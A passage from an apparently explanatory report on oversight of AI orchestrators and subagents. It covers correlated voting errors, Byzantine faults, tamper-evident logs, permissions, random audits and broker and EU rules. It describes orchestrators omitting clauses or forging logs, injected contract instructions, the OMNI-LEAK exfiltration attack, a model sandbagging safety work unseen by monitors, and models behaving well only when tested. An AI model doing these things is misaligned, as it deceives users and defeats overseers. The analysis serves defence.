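The rule shows why the number of separate paths matters. Suppose U can choose among M orchestrators that have nothing in common. After each job, one of them raises its price by 2.6 and the other M − 1 lower theirs by 1.2, so the average price changes by

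(2.6 − 1.2 × (M − 1)) ÷ M

This is +0.7 with two orchestrators, about +0.07 with three and −0.25 with four. In the long simulations, costs likewise dropped to zero once the two parties had more than three paths without a shared intermediary. Paths that share an intermediary don't help as much, because that intermediary succeeds whichever of those paths wins and so keeps raising its price.

The exact threshold of four is not reliable. The model predicted that the cheapest path in the random network would cost 76 tokens, but real people charged 28. It also predicts that two competing orchestrators will slowly raise their prices, but the students in Choi and colleagues' experiment kept only about 5% when each of two paths had one intermediary. The more general lesson, that U should consider what routes have in common when counting them, seems safer. If O and P both buy legal research from the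 same company, that company gets paid whichever one U picks.

### Clients who can choose their broker

Competition may also make brokers work harder for their clients. In *Agents of Order?*, de Jong, Berenschot and colleagues (2023) compared studies of brokers who connect poor communities with governments, companies and armies. They argue that clients do better when they can choose among several brokers, especially if those brokers have access to several patrons (the people who control the money or services).

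According to research on Indian slums, neighbourhoods with more brokers from a wider range of backgrounds were generally better at getting government money for public services. In Argentine neighbourhoods where one party dominated, its brokers could threaten to cut disloyal residents off from state benefits. Some militias in Rio de Janeiro largely monopolised a neighbourhood's connections to the authorities, and residents had to put up with their violence.

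Competition helps whichever side can choose between partners, which isn't always the client. Western armies in Afghanistan took their interpreters' requests seriously when they had few interpreters. Once they had a large reserve, they could abandon the ones who had come to depend on them. In Indonesia, politicians competing for a limited number of brokers gave them a lot of money without knowing whether they would use it to mobilise voters. Suppliers competing for recommendations from a few popular orchestrators could end up in the same position, and U might pay higher prices as a result.

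These are mostly case studies, and neighbourhoods with many brokers may differ in other ways, such as being larger or better organised. Slum residents can also see whether a broker got the street paved, whereas U can't see that O left out a price clause. If she chooses between orchestrators by how clear and friendly their reports are, they will compete on those qualities. Competition therefore limits fees, which she can compare, better than it limits omissions.

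### Hearing from every subagent

A direct line gives U more answers to compare, but more answers don't always lead to a better decision. TrustFork, the benchmark in which one of four subagents is dangerous, tested this with orchestrators. In some tasks the orchestrator could consult any number of subagents, and in others it had to consult all four before its final decision.

Mao and colleagues looked at tasks in which at least one subagent gave an unsafe answer. When orchestrators consulted all four subagents, they adopted an unsafe answer in 33.5% of these tasks, down from 63.8%. The share of tasks in which the risk spread through the work fell by only about five percentage points, from 28.6%, and it rose slightly for two of the eight orchestrators.

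One reason is that the extra subagents often supported the risky answer. Consulting all four subagents raised the share of tasks with supporting evidence from 39.0% to 64.5%, and the share with contradicting evidence from 16.2% to 35.2%. In almost half of tasks, nothing contradicted any answer.

Timing probably matters too. The orchestrator had to hear from everyone before its final decision, but not before its first action. When a correction arrived before the first action, the risk later spread in 13.4% of tasks. When it arrived afterwards, the risk spread in 56.5%, even though the orchestrator eventually changed its decision. Some of this gap may exist because the late corrections came in harder tasks. Still, a second opinion on the contract is more useful to U before she signs it.

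When one subagent recommended something dangerous, a safer answer was present in 84.0% of tasks but decided the outcome in only 25.0%. In the others, the orchestrator didn't necessarily follow the dangerous answer, since it might have refused both or combined them. But a lot of good advice seems to have made no difference. If P's warnings reach U only through O, they could easily make no difference either.

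The warnings should perhaps also come from another company's model, since corrections from the orchestrator's own model family seemed to work less well.

### Three votes, fewer than three opinions

Suppose O, P and a third orchestrator, Q, each miss a dangerous clause in 10% of contracts. A majority misses it if at least two of them do. If their mistakes are independent, the probability of this is

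3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

or 2.8%. If they always make the same mistakes, the majority misses the clause in 10% of contracts, and P and Q have added nothing.

Real models fall between these extremes. In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on yes-or-no questions, such as whether a program was correct or a piece of evidence supported a claim. They estimated how strongly a shared hidden factor, like a confusing phrase, pushed two models towards the same error. On a scale from 0 (independence) to 1 (complete overlap), the median estimate was 1.00 when the same model answered again, and the average was about 0.6 for openly available models from different families.

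The table applies their model to three orchestrators that each misjudge 10% of good contracts and 10% of bad ones.

| Rule and mistake | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.6 | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority decides, bad contract accepted | 2.8% | 7.3% | 10% |
| One objection is enough, bad contract accepted | 0.1% | 2.2% | 10% |
| One objection is enough, good contract rejected | 27.1% | 20.5% | 10% |

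At a correlation of 0.6, voting therefore loses more than half of its benefit. Even an unlimited number of such orchestrators would accept 4.9% of bad contracts by majority vote, because some contracts mislead most models. *Odds Law* (2026) proves more generally that as a group with shared influences grows, its majority ends up wrong in exactly those cases where a typical member is more likely to be wrong than right.

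Another way to express the loss is to ask how many independent voters a group is worth. If n voters' errors have an average correlation of r, the answer is roughly

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

By this formula, *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) calculates that eight attempts by one model at a mathematics problem are worth 2.6 votes when r is 0.3. Telling the model to use a different strategy each time sounds like a good remedy, but it didn't work. (This r measures the overlap in the errors themselves, so it isn't directly comparable with Li and Hai's 0.6.)

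Correlated errors can also make a majority vote less accurate than the individual voters. If three orchestrators each miss the clause in 10 of 100 contracts, and exactly two of them share every miss, the majority misses it in 15. According to *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), a majority's error rate is at most twice the average error rate of its members.

Language models that answer a question wrongly often choose the same wrong answer. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they agreed 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Better orchestrators will make fewer mistakes, but a second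 orchestrator may be less likely to catch those that remain.

The closest test to the contract review is *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). Models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. The weaker models in the group must account for part of that gap. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, so when the vote was wrong, some model in the group was usually right.

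This suggests that a majority vote is the wrong rule for omissions. If Q alone reports that the supplier can raise its price without limit, U doesn't need P to agree, because she can look up the clause. The second and third rows of the table show that acting on any single objection lets through far fewer bad contracts but raises many more false alarms, which matter little if each takes two minutes to check. Li and Hai's results also support choosing the rule according to how serious each kind of error is. Doing so reduced their measure of losses from 60.25 under majority voting to 52.50, and taking correlation into account reduced it only a little further, to 50.77.

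### Choosing voters that differ

Using different companies' models reduces shared errors less than one might expect. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that, after accounting for other features such as accuracy, two models from the same company were only about 2 to 7 percentage points more likely to agree on a wrong answer than two from different companies. Li and Hai found no clear effect of model family on errors about bad cases after accounting for the models' ability and the subject. If U does hold a vote, she might still give each family one vote, so that three versions of one model can't outvote two independent models. *Hidden Clones* (2026) recommends this under certain conditions for models that interpret images.

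These measurements all concern honest errors. If the supplier has hidden an instruction in the contract, O, P and Q all read it, and a well-designed one may fool all three. If the orchestrators serve other interests, their correlation depends on who pays them. Three orchestrators from one developer would share its interest in selling its own subagents. Three from different developers might all earn a commission from the same supplier, and they could all vote to sign without making a mistake. To protect against this, U would need to know how each orchestrator's company makes money, which may matter more than which model the orchestrator uses.

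### If one of the orchestrators lies

Computer scientists call a fault Byzantine if the faulty member of a group can behave in any way, including telling different members different things. The name comes from a 1982 paper by Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease, in which generals try to agree on an attack although some of them are traitors. A group needs at least 3f + 1 members to tolerate f faulty ones, so four orchestrators can tolerate one faulty orchestrator, and seven can tolerate two.

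A group of three can't reliably overcome one liar. Suppose the members are O, P and Q, and O tells P that it recommends signing but tells Q that it doesn't. If P then tells Q that O said yes, Q can't tell whether O lied to one of them or P is lying about what O said. With a fourth member, the honest ones can outvote the false account.

The rule assumes that messages are unsigned but arrive on time, everyone knows who sent each one, no more than f members ever fail, and the honest members all follow the same fixed procedure. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) argues that agents built on language models don't fit these assumptions, because their answers vary from run to run, outsiders can't easily verify their reasoning, and the number of compromised agents can grow as malicious instructions spread.

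U may not need the 3f + 1 rule. If O, P and Q each send a report directly to her, none of them can tell different people different things, and she can count the votes herself. Three orchestrators are then enough to outvote one liar, provided the two honest ones are right. Even when the rule applies, it guarantees only that the honest members agree, so if they have all missed the price clause, they will all wrongly report that there isn't one.

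Language models also have trouble reaching agreement. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked groups of four, eight or 16 agents to settle on one of the numbers they had started with. No agent had a reason to prefer any particular number. Even without a malicious agent, only 41.6% of runs ended in valid agreement within 50 rounds. The rate was 46.6% for groups of four and 33.3% for groups of 16. Just telling the agents that some of them might be malicious reduced the larger model's success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%. When the researchers added malicious agents, the groups mostly ran out of time and rarely agreed on a wrong number.

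The two models in this experiment were small, so the rates probably understate what current models can do. But a few lines of code could have picked the lowest number every time, so it makes sense to have the harness count the votes rather than have the orchestrators negotiate a result.

### Tests of fault-tolerant teams

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* that groups of seven AI agents stayed fairly accurate even when six were faulty, although the classical limit requires fewer than a third to be faulty. However, the faulty agents seem to have been weaker models that gave poor answers, not agents trying to deceive the rest. An honest agent can often recognise a good argument among bad ones, but the classical limit has to hold even when faulty agents deceive perfectly.

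In their star network of one strong agent and six faulty ones, the agents' final accuracy on a safety task was 94.29% when the strong agent was in the centre and 34.29% when it was at the edge. On mathematics problems the gap was much smaller, 87.14% against 74.29%. Each task had only ten questions, so these figures are rough, but they suggest that a faulty agent in the centre can make it harder for a good answer to reach the others.

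To improve such groups, Zheng and colleagues gave more weight to agents with more confidence in their answers. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, tested this weighting with a group that included four strong agents, two weak ones and a malicious one that always claimed to be certain. On 30 commonsense questions, with every agent connected to every other, average accuracy fell from 69.0% to 14.3%. Lee and colleagues' method, in which each agent scores the answers it receives and can discard the worst, kept accuracy at 69.5%. So P should judge O's report by the contract and the subagents' evidence, and ignore how sure O sounds. Lee and colleagues' method may work less well on contracts, because the test questions all had one correct answer.

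PANDA handles a different kind of failure well. When Laws and Nita-Rotaru made at least one agent crash during every task, PANDA finished all the tasks and three other systems finished none. In another test, one agent always returned an irrelevant search result. PANDA replaced it, and its orchestrated teams gave exactly the right answer 64.0% of the time, compared with 66.5% in a separate test without faults.

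Crashes and irrelevant results are easy to notice, but a missing clause is harder to spot because the orchestrator still delivers its report on time, in the right format and about the right contract. PANDA can also give the same task to several agents at once, but it accepts the first successful answer and cancels the rest. U can still get a wrong answer if it arrives first, although she doesn't have to wait for a crashed agent.

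### What the extra routes cost

An orchestrated team already takes about four times as many turns as a single agent. When Kim and colleagues added some direct links between subagents, the number of turns rose by about another 60%. It isn't clear that the links were worth the extra turns, since success fell from 63% to 60% in financial analysis and rose from 28% to 35% in Minecraft planning. A direct line from U to the subagents could add far fewer turns, because she would use it only when she had a question.

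On the same figures, a second orchestrator with its own subagents would bring the total to nearly eight times the turns of a single agent, and a third would bring it to nearly 12 times. If the orchestrators work at the same time, U waits only for the slowest. P could save money by reusing the answers of O's subagents, but it would then be limited to the questions O chose to ask them.

Discussion among the orchestrators adds more model calls. Lee and colleagues' method requires n × (1 + 2T) calls for n agents and T rounds, so three orchestrators make 15 calls if they discuss their reports for two rounds, compared with three if they only answer. With PANDA, teams run by an orchestrator took 465 seconds to answer 200 questions, with an exact accuracy of 66.5%. Teams whose members voted on a plan and debated the answers took 714 seconds and reached 70.0%. When each agent could search only half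 of the material, the debating teams had a larger advantage in accuracy (56.0% against 45.5%), but they took 1,038 seconds instead of 595.

In some protocols, one agent at a time leads the group. Jo (2025) points out in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* that a series of malicious leaders can force the group to start over repeatedly, which is slow when every step needs a model call. In Jo's alternative, several agents answer at once and others score the answers independently, so no leader can hold up the rest.

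The biggest drawback of adding P may be the time it takes U. She hired O to avoid reading four reports, and with P she has two long ones to compare. She could use P only for contracts where a missed clause would be expensive. She could also ask another model to list the differences between the reports, but that model would decide which disagreements she sees. That model would have a smaller job than O, though, and she could check its list against the two reports.

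## Which checks on an orchestrator work?

To find out whether O did a review properly, U can check particular decisions, which costs less than paying a second orchestrator to repeat the whole review. The harness could log O's instructions, show U the subagents' answers, grant permissions in O's place and delay irreversible actions until another agent has looked at them. An auditor could redo a few randomly chosen reviews. Researchers have tested only some of these checks on AI. For others, the best evidence comes from stockbrokers and search engines, which also make choices for other people and have legal duties about how they make them.

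### Records that the orchestrator can't edit

If the orchestrator tells a user that another agent compared prices, the user needs another source to find out whether that agent ever ran. The harness can provide one because every message passes through it. A log that the orchestrator wrote would be much weaker evidence, since an orchestrator that invents a price comparison can also invent a log entry for it.

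The log should contain O's exact instructions, the subagents' full answers, the permissions each subagent had and the name of the model that actually answered. It also needs timestamps to distinguish a warning that arrived after O had acted from one that O ignored. Many logs probably lack some of this information, judging by the forensic work that Guerin and colleagues cite.

If O's maker also runs the harness, it could alter the log later. U's company can guard against this without storing the whole log itself. The harness could send U's company a fingerprint of the day's log every evening. A fingerprint is a short number calculated from the log's text, and it would change if anyone changed an entry. This wouldn't expose an entry that was false or missing from the start, so it helps mostly against a maker that starts altering the log after a complaint.

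A log opens O's choice of subagents, its instructions and its use of their answers to scrutiny. It reveals less about how O divides the task, since a question that nobody asked leaves no entry. For routine work, a checklist can partly fill that gap. If U's company requires every supplier review to cover solvency, price changes, liability and data security, the harness can hold back the report until O has assigned all four. This check doesn't show whether O asked a good question about solvency, and it won't catch a risk that isn't on the list.

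Logs are also better at showing what O did than why. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. Even a complete log may therefore show that O ignored B's warning but not why.

### Reading what the subagents wrote

If U can read the subagents' answers, O is less able to judge them unfairly or misreport them. The harness should deliver the answers to U, because O could leave one out if it forwarded them. The harness should also show U the assignments O gave, since a leading question can make an honest answer misleading.

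The drawback is that U has to read all four answers. If each takes her 15 minutes, she spends an hour on work she wanted O to save her. She could instead let the harness pick one answer at random for her to compare with the report. If O distorts one of the four answers in every review, she has a 25% chance of reading the distorted one each time. Over ten reviews, she has a 94% chance (1 − 0.75¹⁰) of reading at least one distorted answer, though she still has to notice the distortion.

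There is an easier option for the most serious findings. If every subagent's answer has a separate line for urgent warnings, the harness can copy those lines below O's summary, where O can't remove them. Because the harness can't judge what matters, this protects U only if the subagents use the line sensibly. They might fill it with trivia, or leave it empty because O's question steered them away from the problem.

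### Who grants the permissions

Companies often require one employee to approve a payment and another to make it. TrustFork had a similar division, because the orchestrator could change files only through its subagents. But the orchestrator also decided what each subagent could do, and a label could influence that decision. When Mao and colleagues swapped the labels for expensive and cheap models, the share of tasks in which the dangerous subagent received permission rose from 13.9% to 19.2%. A harness that grants permissions by task, regardless of the label, would prevent this error.

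Choosing who checks the work raises the same problem. Mao and colleagues recorded self-verification, in which an agent checks its own work, in 3,712 (13%) of the valid runs. A harness could reject such checks.

Private data can still leak when each subagent has fixed permissions. In the OMNI-LEAK attack, Naik and colleagues extracted private data through an orchestrator even though the access controls worked as designed. To prevent this, the harness would need a rule about what agents can do in combination. For example, once a subagent has read a user's confidential files, the harness could mark the subagent's answer and everything anyone writes after reading it, and stop marked text from leaving the company until that user approves.

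O reads A's answer, so nearly everything O writes afterwards would carry the mark. If U has to approve 30 messages a day, she will soon approve them without reading them. It is probably better to interrupt her only for a few kinds of action, such as payments, deletions and messages to outsiders.

It also matters who writes the rules. If U suspects that O's maker earns a commission when she signs, the maker shouldn't decide whether O may sign for her.

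### Three defences in three harnesses

Mao and colleagues tried three defences in TrustFork. One hid the subagents' labels from the orchestrator. Another kept the labels and added proof that they were genuine. The third required a check before any change to the computer. They tested each defence with only MiniMax-M3 as the orchestrator, in the harnesses OpenCode, OpenClaw and Pi.

Eight measures covered what went wrong, including whether the orchestrator missed the danger, whether it failed to change course after new evidence and how much harm remained at the end. Lower scores are better on all of them.

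| | OpenCode | OpenClaw | Pi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final harm, no defence | 17.6 | 16.7 | 20.6 |
| Final harm, labels hidden | 18.1 | 14.4 | 22.1 |
| Final harm, labels proved genuine | 24.1 | 16.9 | 23.4 |
| Final harm, check first | 17.3 | 17.7 | 21.6 |
| Measures improved, labels hidden | 7 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Measures improved, labels proved genuine | 4 of 8 | 1 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Measures improved, check first | 6 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 6 of 8 |

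Hiding the labels improved 20 of the 24 results. The orchestrator's failures to notice danger fell by 6 to 9 points in every harness, which is consistent with labels distracting it from the evidence. But final harm rose slightly in two of the three harnesses, and no defence reduced it in more than one. Hiding labels therefore seems to improve the orchestrator's decisions, but there is no clear evidence so far that it prevents harm.

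Many of the changes in harm are too small to mean much, especially since an AI judge assigned the scores. The largest is the rise from 17.6 to 24.1 when OpenCode proved the labels genuine. This defence raised final harm in every harness, though by only 0.2 in OpenClaw. Mao and colleagues attribute this to proof making a label more persuasive. That seems plausible, because a genuine label establishes which model a subagent is, and the dangerous subagent may well be a top model. Likewise, proof that B runs on the best legal model wouldn't show that B is right about the liability clause.

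U still has reason to want accurate labels, since a reseller may have substituted another model or a safety filter may have sent the request to a weaker one. The harness can hide the labels from O and record the true ones in the log. O could then no longer save the strongest model for the hardest questions, so the harness or the developer would have to decide when to use it.

Checking first improved most measures in OpenCode and Pi but worsened six of the eight in OpenClaw. Mao and colleagues attribute this to missing evidence, because OpenClaw showed its orchestrators a safer answer in only a fifth of tasks. Having to appoint a checker may also have made results worse by giving the orchestrator another chance to appoint the wrong agent. The score for granting authority without good grounds got worse in all three harnesses under this defence, most in OpenClaw, where it rose from 5.2 to 9.0.

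The requirement also didn't ensure that the check finished before the action. The check finished first in 91.1% of tasks in OpenCode, up from 82.5%, and in 75.6% of tasks in OpenClaw, up from 66.9%. A strict gate in the harness would block the action until the check finished.

In OpenCode, tasks took 341 seconds each with checking first, compared with 153 without a defence. That may overstate the delay checking causes, because tasks took 270 seconds with hiding the labels and 266 with proving them, although neither should require much extra work. Checking first added about 30% to the time in OpenClaw and about 42% in Pi. An extra three minutes matters little before U signs a five-year contract, but it is a long delay if it applies to every file an agent edits.

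### Before the action or after it

Checks also need to come early. In TrustFork, risk spread about four times as often when a correction arrived after the first action as when it arrived before.

The risk also spread less often when the work was assigned to subagents that the evidence supported (6.5% of tasks) than when the orchestrator stuck to its earlier preference (48.1%). Harder tasks may again explain part of the gap.

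Checking only the orchestrator's decision would miss some dangerous actions. A subagent carried out the dangerous action in 42.6% of tasks where the orchestrator adopted unsafe advice, and in 12.2% of tasks where it did not. To stop the latter cases, the harness has to pause the action itself, regardless of what the orchestrator concluded.

Systems that checked more often before acting tended to spread less risk. Within OpenClaw, GLM-5.2 had an independent check before the action in 62.7% of tasks, and risk spread in 10.2%. For MiniMax-M2.5, the figures were 7.5% and 56.8%. Across all 16 systems the relationship was much weaker, with a correlation of −0.39. Models that check more are probably also better in other ways.

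Sometimes the harness can make an action reversible instead. If it moves deleted files to a holding folder for 30 days, a correction the next morning can still restore them. It can't undo a signed contract or a sent email, so the extra minutes are best used on those.

### Auditing one task in 20

Random audits cover only a few tasks, unlike the checks described so far, which apply to every task. The auditor can therefore examine each audited task thoroughly by reading the contract, the log and the subagents' answers.

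Suppose U's company gives O 400 reviews a year and O manipulates 20 of them. After each report arrives, the auditor selects it with a probability of 5%. Each manipulated review escapes selection with a probability of 0.95, so the chance of selecting at least one of the 20 is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64

or 64%. To raise this to 95%, the company would have to audit about 14% of reviews. If O manipulates only one review in the whole year, a 5% audit has a 5% chance of finding it.

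Detection is useful by itself, but deterrence requires a penalty. If a manipulated review earns O's company a gain of g, and the company pays a penalty of F when the auditor catches it, manipulation stops paying only if

0.05 × F > g, so F > 20 × g

With a commission of $500, the penalty would have to exceed $10,000. Losing U as a customer counts towards the penalty, but if she pays $20 a month, losing her costs O's company only $240 a year. The rest would have to come from a contract, a regulator or other customers who hear about it.

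The company can make better use of its auditor by checking valuable contracts more often. If the penalty is $10,000, auditing 5% of reviews deters manipulation worth up to $500. A contract that would earn O's company $2,000 needs an audit rate above 20%, while one worth $100 needs only a rate above 1%.

These numbers hold only if the auditor always recognises manipulation. If the auditor recognises it only half the time, the chance of catching at least one of the 20 falls to 40%, and the penalty must exceed 40 times the gain. If O also misses the price clause by accident in one review in ten, 20 audits will find about two accidental omissions for every deliberate one. Treating every omission as fraud would punish honest companies for ordinary errors.

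The auditor could reduce this problem by submitting invented contracts in pairs that are identical except for one clause, which hurts U in one contract and helps her in the other. If the orchestrator reports only the helpful clauses, a lack of space doesn't explain the omissions. The test fails if the orchestrator can tell invented contracts from real ones and behaves well only on the invented ones.

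Some misconduct may also leave too little evidence, like the overbilling that Qiu and colleagues designed to get past even a well-informed auditor. You can't count on another AI to notice, either. OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without saying so, and that the company's monitors mostly missed it.

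The calculation also assumes that whoever causes the manipulation responds to penalties. A company that earns commissions presumably does. If O has picked up a goal of its own in training, a fine may not deter it, although it gives O's developer a reason to retrain it. If the supplier planted an instruction in the contract, O's company pays the fine and the supplier loses nothing. Audits still help in both cases because they show that something is wrong, but the factor of 20 no longer predicts whether the manipulation will stop.

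### What duties on stockbrokers achieved

When a small investor in the United States orders shares through an app, the broker usually sends the order to a wholesaler, a trading firm that fills it directly instead of passing it to a stock exchange. The broker is a kind of router. Some wholesalers pay brokers for these orders (called payment for order flow), which gives brokers a reason to prefer the wholesaler that pays most.

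To address this conflict, American rules require brokers to look for the best terms reasonably available to their customers, a duty called "best execution". Brokers must also publish where they send orders and what they receive for them. Customers see the price of each trade, but not the price another broker would have got.

Schwarz, Barber and colleagues (2025), in *The “Actual Retail Price” of Equity Trades*, compared brokers' pricing by placing the same orders at the same time through six accounts at five brokers, for a total of 85,000 trades. The trading took nearly six months and peaked at more than 1,000 trades a day, according to WashU Olin's *Study finds ‘astonishing’ differences in brokers’ pricing of stock trades* (2022).

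Not counting commissions, the average cost of buying and then selling shares ranged from 0.07% in the cheapest account to 0.46% in the most expensive, or from $7 to $46 on $10,000 of shares. Schwarz and colleagues traced the gap to the wholesalers, which systematically gave different brokers different prices for the same trade. They estimate that each hundredth of a percentage point costs small investors across the market $2.8 billion a year.

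A broker can also raise its customers' costs by choosing the wrong wholesaler. *Who Is Minding the Store?* (Huang, Jorion and colleagues, 2024) studied 150,000 trades and found that some wholesalers were persistently more expensive than others for the same broker's customers. Most brokers hardly changed their routing and kept sending orders to the expensive ones. In a simulation, choosing wholesalers by their past performance cut trading costs by 34%.

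That figure holds only if wholesalers don't change their prices in response. In a 2023 letter to the American market regulator, the SEC, Huang and colleagues acknowledged that more active routing might even be counterproductive. The effect of competition is clearer, since the existing wholesalers reduced trading costs by 14% after a new one entered the market.

How much damage the payments do is less clear. Schwarz and colleagues found that differences in payment for order flow did not explain the differences in price between brokers, but their six accounts were too few to rule out an effect. *Price Improvement and Payment for Order Flow*, a randomised trial that compared brokers with direct access to the market, suggests that there is an effect, because brokers that earned comparatively more from these payments, such as Robinhood, gave customers negligible improvements in price.

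The conflict may also be worse outside ordinary shares. Ernst and Spatt (2022), in *Payment for Order Flow And Asset Choice*, found that the payments are small for shares and large for options on individual companies. Experiments with shares could therefore miss the cases where a broker has the most to gain.

The duties have not made brokers equally good for their customers, but these studies can't show whether the duties helped, because none compared the market with one that lacked them. Customers still can't see how well their broker's choices turn out. Huang and colleagues asked the SEC for disclosure of the prices that each pair of broker and wholesaler delivers. They also suggested requiring brokers to justify keeping their routing unchanged when some wholesalers are materially better.

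A general duty for O to act in U's interest would probably have similar weaknesses. Suppose O's company disclosed that it sends legal questions to subagent B and earns 2% from the supplier. U would know to be sceptical, but she wouldn't know whether another orchestrator would have found the price clause. She would learn more from published results on how often O, working with B, misses such clauses. These results would be harder to produce than figures on trading costs, because contract reviews aren't interchangeable in the way that two orders for the same share at the same moment are.

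### A ban on favouring one's own services

Best execution requires a broker to do well for its customers, whereas the European Union's Digital Markets Act (DMA) prohibits certain conflicts of interest. The DMA applies to companies that the European Commission has designated as "gatekeepers" because they own very large platforms between businesses and their customers. Article 6(5) prohibits gatekeepers from ranking their own services more favourably than similar services from other companies.

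In *Case DMA.100193* (2026), decided on 23 July, the European Commission found that Google Search had broken this rule. Rijo (2026), in *Google faces cease-and-desist orders on nine services in EU search decision*, describes the Commission's three-part test. Google breaks the rule if it offers a service distinct from search alongside its results, other companies offer similar services that Google also ranks, and Google treats its own more favourably.

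Nine services failed the test, including flight search, hotel search and a solitaire game. A search for "play solitaire" shows a game written by Google's own programmers at the top of the page. The Commission treated the game as a separate service rather than a search result because Google didn't find it by searching the web.

The test would suit orchestrators in one respect, because none of its parts depends on intent. It is hard to say why TrustFork's orchestrators favoured subagents from their own model family, but a regulator applying the test wouldn't need to know. The regulator would still need to find out whether those subagents were better at the work, since choosing the best subagent is not favouritism.

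However, evidence would be harder to collect than in Google's case, where anyone can open a search page and see where Google puts its own flight service. The orchestrator's choices of subagents aren't publicly visible, so a regulator would depend on the harness's logs.

Google's fine for this 28-month breach was also modest, at €460 million. Rijo puts that at 0.13% of the turnover of its parent company, Alphabet, or about 11 hours of revenue. Because the favouritism was in plain view, the fine didn't have to be 20 times Google's gain to deter it, but it did have to exceed the gain, and outsiders don't know how large that was. The Commission's order to stop, which it can enforce with further penalty payments, may matter more than the fine.

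### Whether the European rules cover AI agents

Most AI services are still outside the ban. The European Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026), its first review of the DMA, concluded in April that the law did not need revision. The law then covered seven companies and 23 of their services. The Commission can designate virtual assistants, but none of the 23 services was one. It said it would assess whether some AI services should count as virtual assistants, but as of early December 2026 it does not appear to have designated any.

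The DMA can cover an AI feature if it is part of a service the Commission has already designated, and the Commission says it is monitoring such features. But its decision on Google Search left out AI Overviews, the AI summaries Google shows above its results.

The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, called the review a missed opportunity to deal with AI and cloud computing. ICLE's *The DMA Meets the New Intermediaries*, a white paper on AI agents, argues that rules like the DMA could soon be out of date because lawmakers wrote them without AI specifically in mind. One reason to wait is that a list of dominant agents drawn up in early 2026 would have left out both Muse and Dots. But the investigation of Google Search took more than two years to reach a decision, and a similar delay would give a dominant agent plenty of time to become hard to replace.

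The Commission has done more to make switching easier. In July 2026 it ordered Google to open Android to rival AI assistants. *Rival AI assistants could soon gain full access to Android features* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that users will be able to call up their preferred assistant by voice and have it act in their apps. Google has until July 2027 to comply, according to Telecompaper's *Google given a year to open up Android to other AI assistants*.

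Google objects that giving outside companies such deep access endangers users' security. It has an obvious interest in saying so, but the objection has some merit, because an assistant that can read one app and send messages through another combines the same abilities that OMNI-LEAK exploited. Having the phone enforce permissions, instead of the assistant, would reduce the risk for Google's own assistant as much as for its rivals'.

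A different European law, the Digital Services Act, already requires audits of one AI service. On 31 August 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine under the Act. ChatGPT's search function must now undergo independent audits and risk assessments, and OpenAI must give access to data (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*). These duties apply to a service that can search, in principle, all websites, so they probably would not cover an orchestrator that passes U's contract to four subagents without searching the web, even if it had as many users.
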